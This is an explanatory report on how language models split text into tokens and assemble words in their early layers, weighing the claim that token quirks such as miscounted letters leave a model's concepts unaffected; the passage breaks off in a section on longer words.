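# Early-layer detokenization and the claim that token quirks leave a language model's concepts unaffected

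## Tokens, layers and the methods used to look inside a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It works on tokens, which are units of text that may be a word, a piece of a word, a single character or a byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before the model receives it. It usually gives a common word its own token, but it splits rarer words into pieces, many of which mean nothing on their own. The model's early layers then combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word, a process researchers call detokenization.

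Language models make some mistakes that depend on how the tokenizer happened to cut the text, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Such mistakes are token quirks. Some people argue that token quirks reveal nothing about a model's concepts, because the early layers turn tokens into words, a process called detokenization, and all later layers work on words and concepts. To judge this argument, a reader needs to know roughly what a tokenizer does, what a model's layers do, and what researchers can and cannot learn by looking at those layers.

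### How a tokenizer cuts text

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation systems, which at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way of handling other words. The procedure starts with a body of text and a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, then repeats both steps. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, so developers set the final size by choosing the number of merges.

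Their toy example uses the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The procedure joins "r" to a mark for the end of a word, then "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to the word-final "r". The word "lower" is not on the list, but the tokenizer can write it as two tokens, "low" and "er".

Here the cut happens to fall between two meaningful parts, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this, because it counts frequencies and ignores meaning. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry", with no space before it, into "str", "aw" and "berry". A leading space, a capital letter or a bracket can change the result. The same vocabulary contains 11 versions of "apple", and the model has to learn separately that they all spell the same word.

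Tokenizers also differ in vocabulary size and in how they split words. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 of them, with vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000. One tokenizer may keep "dogs" as a single token while another splits it into "dog" and "s". A model using the second tokenizer can reuse what it has learned about "dog", but it has to combine that with the plural ending.

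A given tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tokenizer breaks new text into bytes and applies its learned merges in a fixed order, which produces the canonical split. The vocabulary nearly always allows alternative splits, which are different sequences of tokens that spell the same string. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the example of "table", which can be one token or the pair "ta" + "ble". If the tokenizer normally produces the single token, the pair is an alternative split.

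*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) formally states a simple test for whether a token sequence is canonical. A sequence δ is canonical exactly when joining its tokens into text and running the tokenizer on that text returns the same tokens. In symbols, τ(κ(δ)) = δ, where κ joins tokens into text and τ splits text into tokens. With GPT-2's tokenizer, "th" + "e" fails because the tokenizer returns the single token "the". The canonical split is not always the one a person would choose. For example, "Th" + "ing" also fails, because the tokenizer returns "T" + "hing".

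Developers pass all training text through the tokenizer, so alternative splits never occur in the training data. Even a string as short as "Hello, world" has hundreds of them, and the number grows exponentially with length. Researchers can bypass the tokenizer and give a model one of these splits directly, which changes the tokens but not the text.

### One word through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. Suppose a text contains the word "table" in its alternative split, with "ta" at one position in the sequence and "ble" at the next.

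The model first looks up each token in its embedding table, which holds one vector (a long list of numbers set during training) for every entry in the vocabulary. The vector for "ble" is the same whatever token precedes it, so at this stage nothing at that position indicates the word "table". In Llama 2 7B, the open model on which Busigin and Pinter ran most of their experiments, each vector has 4,096 numbers and then passes through 32 layers.

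Every layer has two parts. One of them, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several units called heads. Each head assigns a weight to every position it can read, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. This allows information about "ta" to reach the position of "ble". A head can read only from the current position and earlier ones, so the position of "ta" never receives anything from "ble", and a representation of the whole word can form only at "ble" or later.

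The other part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately, so it can use information from other positions only after attention has brought it in.

Both parts add their output to the existing vector. If h is the vector at one position when it enters a layer, a the output of attention there and m the output of the MLP, the vector that leaves the layer is

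h′ = h + a + m.

The hidden state at a position after a given layer is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. This running sum, from the bottom of the model to the top, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with each layer reading from it and writing back to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

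After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that the model computes such a prediction at every position, including the position of "ta". To write a longer text, it uses the prediction at the final position to choose a token, appends that token to the input and runs again.

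An ordinary transformer never merges two positions into one, which matters a great deal for the argument about token quirks. If the early layers assemble a good representation of "table" at the position of "ble", the position of "ta" still has its own hidden state in every later layer. Attention in the twentieth or thirtieth layer can read from it as easily as attention in the second. The word therefore has two positions in every layer when it is split into "ta" + "ble", rather than the one it has as a single token. Only experiments can show whether later layers use the extra position.

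### Probes, activation patching and cosine similarity

Hidden states are lists of thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly, so researchers use indirect methods, some of which provide stronger evidence than others.

This report follows *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) in defining a probe as a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values to predict some property of the input. Researchers collect hidden states for many words, label each one with the property (such as the number of times the letter "p" occurs in the word), train the classifier on some of the words and test it on others. If it succeeds on the test words, the hidden states carry information about the property. It is good practice to keep the training and test words strictly apart, because otherwise the probe may have memorised the test words.

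A probe cannot show that the model uses the information it detects, because the classifier has its own weights and can pick up a pattern that no later layer uses. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but no one would conclude that the pond represents the word. On the account of representation they adopt, a hidden state represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, it influences what the model does in a way that fits the task, and the model can get the feature wrong.

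Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found that small open models encode how often a letter occurs in a word but make little or no use of that information when answering. They asked models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to count a given letter in a word, where the right answer was always one, two or three. The models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. But probes on the hidden state at the word's last token recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words on which the model had answered wrongly.

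Activation patching replaces a hidden state to test whether the model uses the information in it. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" in the first run and a prompt about the Colosseum with "Rome" in the second. In the third run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. When this is the state at the word "Tower" in layer 20, the model answers "Paris", so that state was enough, in this setting, to produce the other answer. If the model had still answered "Rome", the relevant information would have been somewhere else.

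One patch on one pair of prompts proves little, so researchers repeat the procedure across layers, positions and many pairs. They often express the effect as a fraction. Take a score for how strongly the model prefers "Paris"; the effect is then

(patched score − Colosseum score) / (Eiffel Tower score − Colosseum score).

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, 1 means it carried over the whole difference, and a negative value means it pushed the model further away from "Paris". Even a value of 1 does not show which information in the vector caused the change, because the researcher replaced the whole vector.

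Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors u and v it equals u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Busigin and Pinter use it to compare the hidden state at the last token of an artificially split word with the state for the same word as one token. They make this comparison at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and call the result canonicity. Canonicity tracks the model's predictions. For the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity, the model's most probable next token matched the one it gave for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

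The similarity scores are still easy to over-read. Successful splits in the main experiments averaged about 0.95, but two vectors with that similarity are about 18 degrees apart, and the component of one perpendicular to the other is almost a third of its length. Zero is also not the natural baseline, since split words scored about 0.43 against the single token for a different word with which they shared one fragment. Measuring similarity, like probing, involves no intervention, so it cannot show whether later computation depends on what the two vectors share or on how they differ.

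### Miscounted letters and misaligned digits

The best-known token quirk is difficulty counting the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that large language models could not do this until recently. The usual explanation is that they receive tokens instead of letters. By January 2026 many models had improved on the plain question, but Rabe and colleagues found that recent models still made errors on small variants of it.

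*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a broader test, which asked eight open-weight models for the length of English words. Without written-out reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more; with reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which could account for some of the decline. But random strings of the same lengths, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces, were if anything easier for the models, so length and unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation. Accuracy also rose with model size within one family, from about 70% at 2 billion parameters to 96% at 27 billion, on English words and random strings combined and with four worked examples in the prompt.

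Splitting words into tokens does not make letter-counting errors inevitable. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up. If "strawberry" is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", the count of r's is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, which is correct.

Digits are the other standard example. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group the digits of a long number in threes, starting from the left. In the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the numbers being added become "830" "208" "0" and "352" "945" "6", and the answer becomes "118" "315" "36", so the answer's groups don't line up with theirs. Commas make the grouping start from the right, which lines the groups up: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, 8 + 3 = 11. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that commas raised accuracy on sums of this kind from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5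 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well with GPT-3.5, which suggests that the grouping mattered more than the familiarity of commas.

The effect still appeared in leading models of 2025. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, had models add numbers of up to 100 digits and found wrong answers that would have been correct, at least in their opening digits, if one of the numbers had been shifted a few places. GPT-5, which also groups digits in threes from the left, did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. These shifts and carrying mistakes together accounted for 62.9% to 92.4% of the errors made by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carrying mistakes looked largely random, so token quirks explain only some of the errors.

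Errors caused by tokenization may be only a problem of input. Millière and Buckner recall the distinction linguists draw between competence and performance, and suggest that a language model's errors, like a person's, do not always show that the underlying ability is missing. A model that counts two r's in "strawberry" may have learned as much about strawberries as one that counts three. But what a model has learned about a word may also remain tied to the tokens that encode it. Problems with letters and digits may simply be the easiest to notice, because the right answers are indisputable.

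## What it means to say that token quirks are peripheral

Whether a miscounted letter is evidence about a model's concepts depends on how far into the model the influence of the tokens reaches. People who think it stops short of the concepts divide the layers into two groups. The periphery is the layers near the input and the output, whose work depends on the particular tokens. The core is the layers in between, which are supposed to work on words and concepts whatever the tokens were. Their argument then runs as follows:

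1. The early layers combine the tokens of each word into a representation of the whole word.
2. From there on, the model's hidden states no longer depend on how the tokenizer split the text.
3. The known token quirks arise in the periphery, either where tokens come in or where the model turns its answer back into tokens.
4. Therefore token quirks leave the model's concepts unaffected.

### Who argues this

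In this form the argument is a reconstruction. Researchers have defended parts of it separately, usually for other purposes.

Of published work, *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to stating the first two premises. They argue that a language model has an "inner lexicon", a store of words that extends beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary and lets the model recognise a word from its pieces. They also report that the model can still recognise words that are split arbitrarily, such as "cats" into "ca" + "ts", and to a lesser degree words with typing errors. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) proposes a similar store, with entries for names such as "Neil Young" and idioms such as "break a leg". In two Llama models, information about the individual tokens faded in the early layers at the last position of such an entry. If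 models do erase this information, that supports the second premise.

The division into a periphery and a core resembles a four-stage hypothesis by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They propose that a model first assembles tokens into words and names, then builds increasingly abstract features, then converts those features into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens its prediction of the next token. They add that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once, so their hypothesis separates the stages less sharply than the argument needs.

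*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes something similar in Claude models. Its method looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Coherent concepts appeared in later layers, then were replaced near the end by representations of the imminent output. But the paper notes that these models have "no obviously separable input processors". The method, in its basic form, also assigns one vector to each entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so it can only pick out concepts that have a single-token name and is poorly suited to showing that the core is independent of the tokenizer.

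The closest evidence on the conclusion itself comes from *Say Anything but This* (2026), which ran more than 11,000 trials asking ten open models to replace words in a text. In some failures, the model produced a new sequence of tokens that spelled the old word, so the text stayed the same. The paper attributes these failures to the tokenizer rather than to gaps in knowledge, which fits the conclusion. But it explains them by saying that models cannot recognise two token sequences as the same content. This is hard to reconcile with the second premise, because a core that no longer depended on how a word was split into tokens should recognise both sequences as the same word.

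Other researchers reject the view that token quirks are peripheral. In *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) call tokens the "eye" of a language model and treat them as the building blocks of its meanings. They accept that the tokenizer is arguably insulated from the main system, but hold that it still affects the model's cognition. They present many of their broader claims as conjectures.

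The third premise is also difficult to assess, because nobody can say where token quirks arise without first knowing which errors are token quirks. In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) doubts that tokens explain the "strawberry" error. Yank-Jacobs argues that the word is so common that its tokens should be familiar to a model however the tokenizer splits it. This is evidence against the idea that models make such errors because the tokens are unfamiliar. It is weaker evidence against the usual explanation, that a token doesn't show its letters, because a model can process a token millions of times but rarely encounter its spelling.

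*Understanding LLM Failures* suggests a better way to settle such disputes, which is to treat "a tokenisation error" as a hypothesis about what would happen if one stage changed and everything else stayed fixed. If a model gets a question wrong but answers it correctly when researchers change only how the text is split into tokens, the error depended on the tokens. That doesn't show that the error arose at the edge of the model, because a change to the input can have its effect in any later layer.

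### Competence and performance

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. In 2020, Firestone applied this distinction to machine learning, mainly to image classifiers, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

Firestone's examples come from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that objects fall. But when researchers showed them objects that seemed to float without support, the babies stared at them longer than at objects resting on a surface. They did expect things to fall, but poor control of their hands had hidden it. Researchers also taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky so that the shape of his vocal tract could not hold him back, but he still never acquired its grammar. In both cases, the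 researchers tested whether the suspected obstacle explained the failure by removing it, which they could not have learned by calling it superficial in advance.

Tokens are plausibly such an obstacle. Firestone points out that people see a photograph sharply and in colour only near the centre of their vision, while a program may receive the same photograph equally sharp everywhere. A person and a language model differ at least as much in how they take in the word "strawberry".

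Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the distinction to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence is a bias they call "auxiliary oversight". It ignores auxiliary factors, which affect performance but are not part of the ability being tested. They describe three kinds: irrelevant task demands, limits on how much the model can compute before answering, and interference from another mechanism inside the model.

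Tokenization is not among the three, although Millière and Rathkopf don't claim that their list is complete.

Counting token quirks as an auxiliary demand would be right for some abilities and doubtful for others, by the tests that Millière and Rathkopf provide. In one of their cases, researchers test a model's grammar either by asking it which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two. The direct question often produces worse results. It therefore makes a real demand on the model, and the demand is auxiliary because judging sentences is a different ability from keeping track of grammar. Millière and Rathkopf also offer a causal test, under which a demand is auxiliary if the failure came from parts of the system other than those that explain its successes.

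Whether a token quirk is peripheral depends on the ability in question. A model that counts apples correctly but miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may have failed only because it had to recall how its tokens are spelled, which is separate from counting. But understanding a word of several tokens depends partly on the model's early layers combining those tokens properly. If they combine them badly, the failure comes from the same parts that explain success, so by the causal test it is not auxiliary. Calling the failure a "performance error" therefore does not establish that token quirks leave concepts unaffected. Someone would first have to show that combining tokens into words is not part of what it takes to have the concepts.

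The line between competence and performance is also unclear in a language model. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) notes that researchers disagree on whether the distinction is useful for AI at all. It suggests finding competence in the probabilities a model gives to strings of text, and performance in its answers to prompts. Many effects of tokens would then count against competence, because a model calculates the probability of a string from its tokens.

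There is still a fair reason for leniency. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns researchers against excusing people's slips while holding every slip against a model. But it recommends leniency only if something specific gets in the way of an ability that the model has, and whether this is true of token quirks is in dispute.

### Location, invariance and independence

The claim that a model's concepts don't depend on its tokens can mean at least three things. The weakest is location, meaning that the model assembles tokens into words in its early layers. A stronger version is invariance, meaning that from some layer on, different splits of the same text give nearly the same hidden states. The strongest is independence, meaning that a model trained with a different tokenizer would have learned the same concepts. There is plenty of evidence for location, but it doesn't establish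 invariance or independence.

Busigin and Pinter provide a case where location holds but invariance fails, because early layers assemble a split word but the result depends on where it was split. Llama 2 7B begins this assembly in layer 1, counting from zero. When they split "advanced" into "ad" + "vanced", the model's predictions, such as "technology", were much like those after the intact word. When they split it into "advance" + "d", the likely continuations included "raft" and "iet". The model had apparently treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

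The difference between the two claims is easier to see in symbols. Let x and x′ be two token sequences that spell the same text, and let hₗ(x) be the hidden state after layer l at the last token of some word. Location requires only that hₗ(x) identifies the word once l is past the early layers, and a researcher can check that with one split at a time. Invariance requires a layer L such that

hₗ(x) ≈ hₗ(x′) for every l ≥ L,

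and checking it takes two runs of the model on the same text. The sign ≈ also hides a choice. Later layers can magnify a small difference between two states, so "nearly the same" has to mean close enough that the model goes on to do the same thing.

Ordinary text also splits the same word in several ways. In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett gives the example of "encodings", which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into "enc" + "odings" in lower case and "EN" + "COD" + "INGS" in capitals. The problem therefore remains even though a defender could reasonably reply that "advance" + "d" is an artificial split, absent from training, and that invariance matters only for splits a tokenizer really produces.

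Invariance doesn't establish independence. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts the rare word "misgovern" into "mis" + "g" + "overn". Suppose a model trained on this split produces the same hidden state however the word is cut. Its invariance is perfect, but the state may still be a poor one, because the model learned the word from few sentences and nothing in the tokens connected it to "govern". A second model, whose tokenizer cuts the word into "mis" + "govern", could have drawn on what it had learned about governing. Both models might produce the same state for every split and still represent the word's meaning differently from each other.

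Haslett objects that the work on detokenization leaves open where word meanings come from. Kaplan and colleagues show that a model can map several different splits of a word to the same stored word. This doesn't settle what the model stored there or whether the tokens influenced it during training. Haslett's experiments suggest that the tokens did influence it.

Independence doesn't imply invariance either. Two models with different tokenizers could agree on every concept when each reads text in its own canonical split, yet both could fail on splits they had never seen. An experiment in which a model fails on a strange split therefore counts against the second premise of the argument, but it doesn't by itself show that the tokenizer shaped the model's concepts.

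### Why an early position proves little

People sometimes draw the conclusion straight from the order of the layers: tokens belong to the input, concepts come later, so a problem with tokens cannot be a problem with concepts. The order is real, but it is a feature of every layered network. If h₀ stands for the embeddings of the tokens and fₗ for the work of layer l, then

hₗ = fₗ(hₗ₋₁),

where each h now covers all positions in the text. Layer 20 receives nothing except what layers 1 to 19 have passed on. This would be just as true of a model that never assembled words at all.

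What happens in an early layer can affect later ones. Suppose the first layer of an image classifier turns every picture grey. This fault is as peripheral as possible, but it prevents every later layer from using colour to tell a ripe tomato from a green one. If the first layer instead passes everything on unchanged, every difference in the input reaches the second layer, and possibly the last. The layers are in the same order in both networks, so their order can't be used to tell the networks apart.

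Whether token quirks are peripheral depends on whether the differences between tokens survive into later layers. If two ways of splitting a word led to exactly the same vectors at every position that later layers read, all later computation would be identical. In real models, a split word still occupies more positions than a whole one, and researchers usually find that the state at its last position is similar, but not equal, to the whole word's. They then have to decide how much similarity is enough, and a common way of measuring it can miss the kind of distortion that matters most.

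### A toy example

Take two unrelated words and give each a clean meaning, represented by the vectors a and b. Both have length 1, and because the words are unrelated the vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Now suppose the two words share a token, and that this token leaves a trace in both. Call the trace t, a third vector of length 1 at right angles to a and b, and add half of it to each word:

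a′ = a + 0.5t  
b′ = b + 0.5t

Each new vector has length √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.118. The cosine between a word and its own clean meaning is

1 / 1.118 ≈ 0.89,

which most people would take as a sign that the meaning has come through well. The cosine between the two unrelated words is now

(0.5 × 0.5) / (1.118 × 1.118) = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20.

The similarity between the two unrelated words used to be 0. Their shared token has made them look somewhat alike, and a test that compares each word only with itself would not detect this.

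Even a cosine of 0.20 can change which words are neighbours. Suppose a third word, c, has a cosine of 0.15 with a and is unrelated to b and to the shared token. In the clean version, c is closer to a than b is. After the trace is added, the cosine between a′ and c drops to 0.13, while the cosine between a′ and b′ is 0.20, so the shared token makes the second word wrongly rank as more similar to the first than c is.

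If two unrelated words each have cosine s with their own clean meanings, and they share the whole of the remainder, the cosine between them is 1 − s². This is about 0.10 at s = 0.95 and 0.02 at s = 0.99. A high s therefore limits the similarity that the shared remainder creates between unrelated words, but s has to be very high before that similarity is negligible.

This can matter in practice, as in Kaplan and colleagues' test on artificially split words. They took the hidden state at the last token and looked for the closest entry among the model's own token embeddings. For 93.2% of the split words in Llama 2 7B, the closest entry was the original word in at least one layer. In the toy example, a′ would pass this test easily, since its cosine is 0.89 with a and 0 with b. The test shows that the model can identify the word, but the result would be the same with or without the trace. Invariance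 also requires more than success in at least one layer. The rate peaked at layer 15 and then fell, possibly, as Kaplan and colleagues suggest, because the model had started representing the next token.

If the trace became part of the word's stored meaning during training, comparing different splits of the word would not detect it. Every split would lead to the same vector, a′, so the cosine between any two splits would be exactly 1. The cosine between the unrelated words would still be 0.20.

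The example shows only that such a distortion is possible. In a real model, the remainder might differ from word to word, so unrelated words would not move closer together. Later layers also might not use the remainder. Unrelated words in a real model don't normally have a cosine of zero, so a cosine of 0.20 between two words would mean little by itself. To find such a distortion, researchers have to compare pairs of different words that share a token with pairs that don't, matching the two sets for meaning, length and frequency.

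## How early layers assemble words from subword tokens

There is good evidence that language models combine the tokens of a word in their early layers. Researchers first noticed this in single neurons, then traced it through attention, and by 2026 were altering individual parts of a model to see which ones are necessary. They still disagree about how a model combines the tokens and in which layer the word is complete, and they have found that the process often goes wrong.

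### Neurons that respond to split words

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, introduced the term "de-tokenization" for what the first layers of their model seemed to do. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, cite one of their examples, neurons (units inside an MLP) that responded to "Libertarian", which the model received as the two tokens "Libert" and "arian". Such a neuron depends on both tokens, so attention must already have combined information from them.

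*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched for such neurons using probes that each used only a few neurons, sometimes just one. It found neurons for compound words, but early layers mostly represented a feature through a combination of several neurons that each also helped represent other features, an arrangement called superposition. Neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature were more common in the middle layers.

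In late 2026 several researchers challenged the idea that neurons commonly mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than only at what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

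This last result is compatible with the 2023 findings, because a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still add one concept at a time. One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Researchers also disagree about how much the new results make models easier to understand. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

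The dispute is about whether a neuron that responds to a split word is dedicated to that word or shared. A model could assemble words with either kind, so the dispute has limited bearing on detokenization. But one of Cammarata's examples makes it harder to draw a clean boundary between periphery and core. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. If many neurons develop like this, a single neuron can respond both to a piece of spelling and to a phrase with a related meaning.

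### Attention to the preceding tokens

Lad and colleagues, who describe detokenization as the first of their four stages, removed single layers from a range of models and swapped neighbouring layers. The models usually kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but removing the first layer was catastrophic.

This doesn't prove that the first layer assembles words. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding table, so removing it deprives all later layers of the input they were trained on. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP also run in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives only the current token and can't combine it with other tokens.

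Their evidence from attention is more direct. Early heads attended more to the previous five tokens than later heads did. In Pythia 2.8B, they found a layer 2 head that linked the tokens of four-token words. The last token of such a word attended most strongly to the first, but this pattern was missing when the last four tokens did not form a word.

Kamoda and colleagues found signs of the same process in the smallest GPT-2 model without running it on any text. In GPT-2, the vector at each position begins as the sum of a token embedding e and a position embedding p. To decide how much position i should read from position j, an attention head multiplies the two vectors together through a matrix of weights, W. Multiplying out the sums splits the resulting score into six terms, one of which depends on the two tokens and not on where they stand, apart from a scaling factor:

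eᵢ W eⱼᵀ / (σᵢ σⱼ),

where σᵢ and σⱼ are the scaling factors the model applies to the two vectors. A high value means that the head is biased towards reading token j whenever it processes token i.

They set the current token to "iens" and computed this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7 of the first layer, "sap" had the highest value (forming "sapiens"), followed by "Al" (forming "Aliens"). The terms that depend on position favoured nearby tokens, so the head tends to attend to tokens that are both related and close.

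Head 7 was also the best of the twelve heads at identifying token pairs that are frequent in web text, with an average AUROC of 0.88 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the same head linked "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". It seems to join tokens that often occur together, whether or not they form a single word. The weights of one attention layer can also show only that the layer is likely to combine the right tokens, not whether the model ends up with a usable representation of "sapiens".

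### Recovering the whole word from its last token

Kaplan and colleagues looked for the assembled word in the hidden states of Llama 2 7B. They first tested whether the model distinguishes real words from meaningless strings. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping each one in a typical position, so that "ing" still came at the end. A classifier labelled each test item as a word or nonword by comparing its hidden state with the four nearest ones in the training set.

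At the last token, the classifier did little better than chance in the first few layers. Its accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words it reached only 61%, which suggests that the classifier was not only detecting tokens that often occur together. Its errors, such as rejecting the rare word "Unitarianism" and accepting "nonwith", were fairly sensible.

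Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether they could recover which word the tokens formed, beyond whether they formed a word at all. For artificially split words, they looked for the closest entry in the model's embedding table, and recovery peaked at more than 80% in layer 15. When they used typing errors to break up the words, such as "develoment" for "development", recovery peaked in about the same layer but at only around 40%. Counting success in any layer raised this figure to 66%.

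Words that always consist of several tokens have no entry in the embedding table to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues tested these words by copying the hidden state at the last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. The model had never received such a vector as input, yet it wrote the right word in 64% of cases when the vector came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the right word.

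The rate depended heavily on the kind of text. In a later experiment, a similar test succeeded for 72.9% of multi-token words from English Wikipedia, 58.3% of those from biomedical abstracts and 16% of those from Arabic Wikipedia. The Arabic words were not obscure, since each occurred at least 50 times in the test set. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model has not stored many of them. The test also requires the model to spell each word out again from a single vector, so the model may assemble some of these words but fail at that step.

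They also turned the recovered vectors into new vocabulary entries, so that one position could replace several. After a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged, accuracy at predicting the next token of English Wikipedia was 51.9%, compared with 52.2% for the original model. Using the average of the old tokens' embeddings instead gave 47.3%. The recovered vectors are clearly more useful than these averages, but they are not perfect substitutes for the original tokens. When the next word was one of the new entries, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 28.4%, even when they counted the word's old first token as correct.

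### What layer 1 contributes

Kaplan and colleagues found the assembled word but could say less about which parts of the model built it. Busigin and Pinter designed an experiment to separate the contributions of attention and the MLP in Llama 2 7B. They measured success by canonicity, the similarity at layer 30 between a split word and the same word as one token. They didn't use the final layer because it reshapes the hidden state to produce the next token.

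The experiment used thousands of pairs of split words. The two words in each pair shared exactly one token, and one split had high canonicity while the other had low canonicity. For example, "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" share their last token, but the first split reconstructs "poor" well, with a canonicity of 0.91, while the second reconstructs "error" badly, at 0.48. Since the last token is the same in both, any information that distinguishes the two words at that position must arrive through attention.

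Busigin and Pinter ran the model on "err" + "or" but replaced the attention output in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero), at the position of "or", with the output from "po" + "or". They measured how far this moved the final state towards "poor". Across all such pairs, this replacement closed 53% of the gap between the failed and the successful split, more than replacing any other single component did.

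The replacement changed the model's predictions as well as its internal similarity scores. It raised the share of failed splits that led to the same most probable next token as the intact source word ("poor" in the example) from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for successful splits. Attention output taken from an unrelated word raised the share only to 3.9%.

Pairs that share their first token gave the opposite result. "fo" + "lder" reconstructs "folder" well, at 0.94, but "fo" + "od" reconstructs "food" badly, at 0.51. In these pairs, attention carries nearly the same information about "fo" to the last position. Replacing the layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%.

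Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in information about the earlier token and the MLP combines it with the last one. Their evidence about attention is very strong, but their evidence about the MLP is a little less direct, because its output for "fo" + "lder" also carries information about "lder" itself, and a later layer could be doing some of the combining. The MLP does matter, though. Setting its output in layer 1 to zero lowered average canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Zeroing the layer 0 MLP had a similar effect, while zeroing any single MLP after layer 3 had little effect.

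Layer 1 attention plays a much larger part in assembling words than in relating one word to the next, at least in very short sequences. Busigin and Pinter tested this with 1,000 two-word sequences, paired so that they shared the second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the same replacement closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences, compared with 50.8% for split words.

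### Longer words and other models

A word of four tokens takes more steps to assemble. "anticipation" can be split into "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion", and "participation" into "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". The two differ only in their first token, which is three positions before the last.

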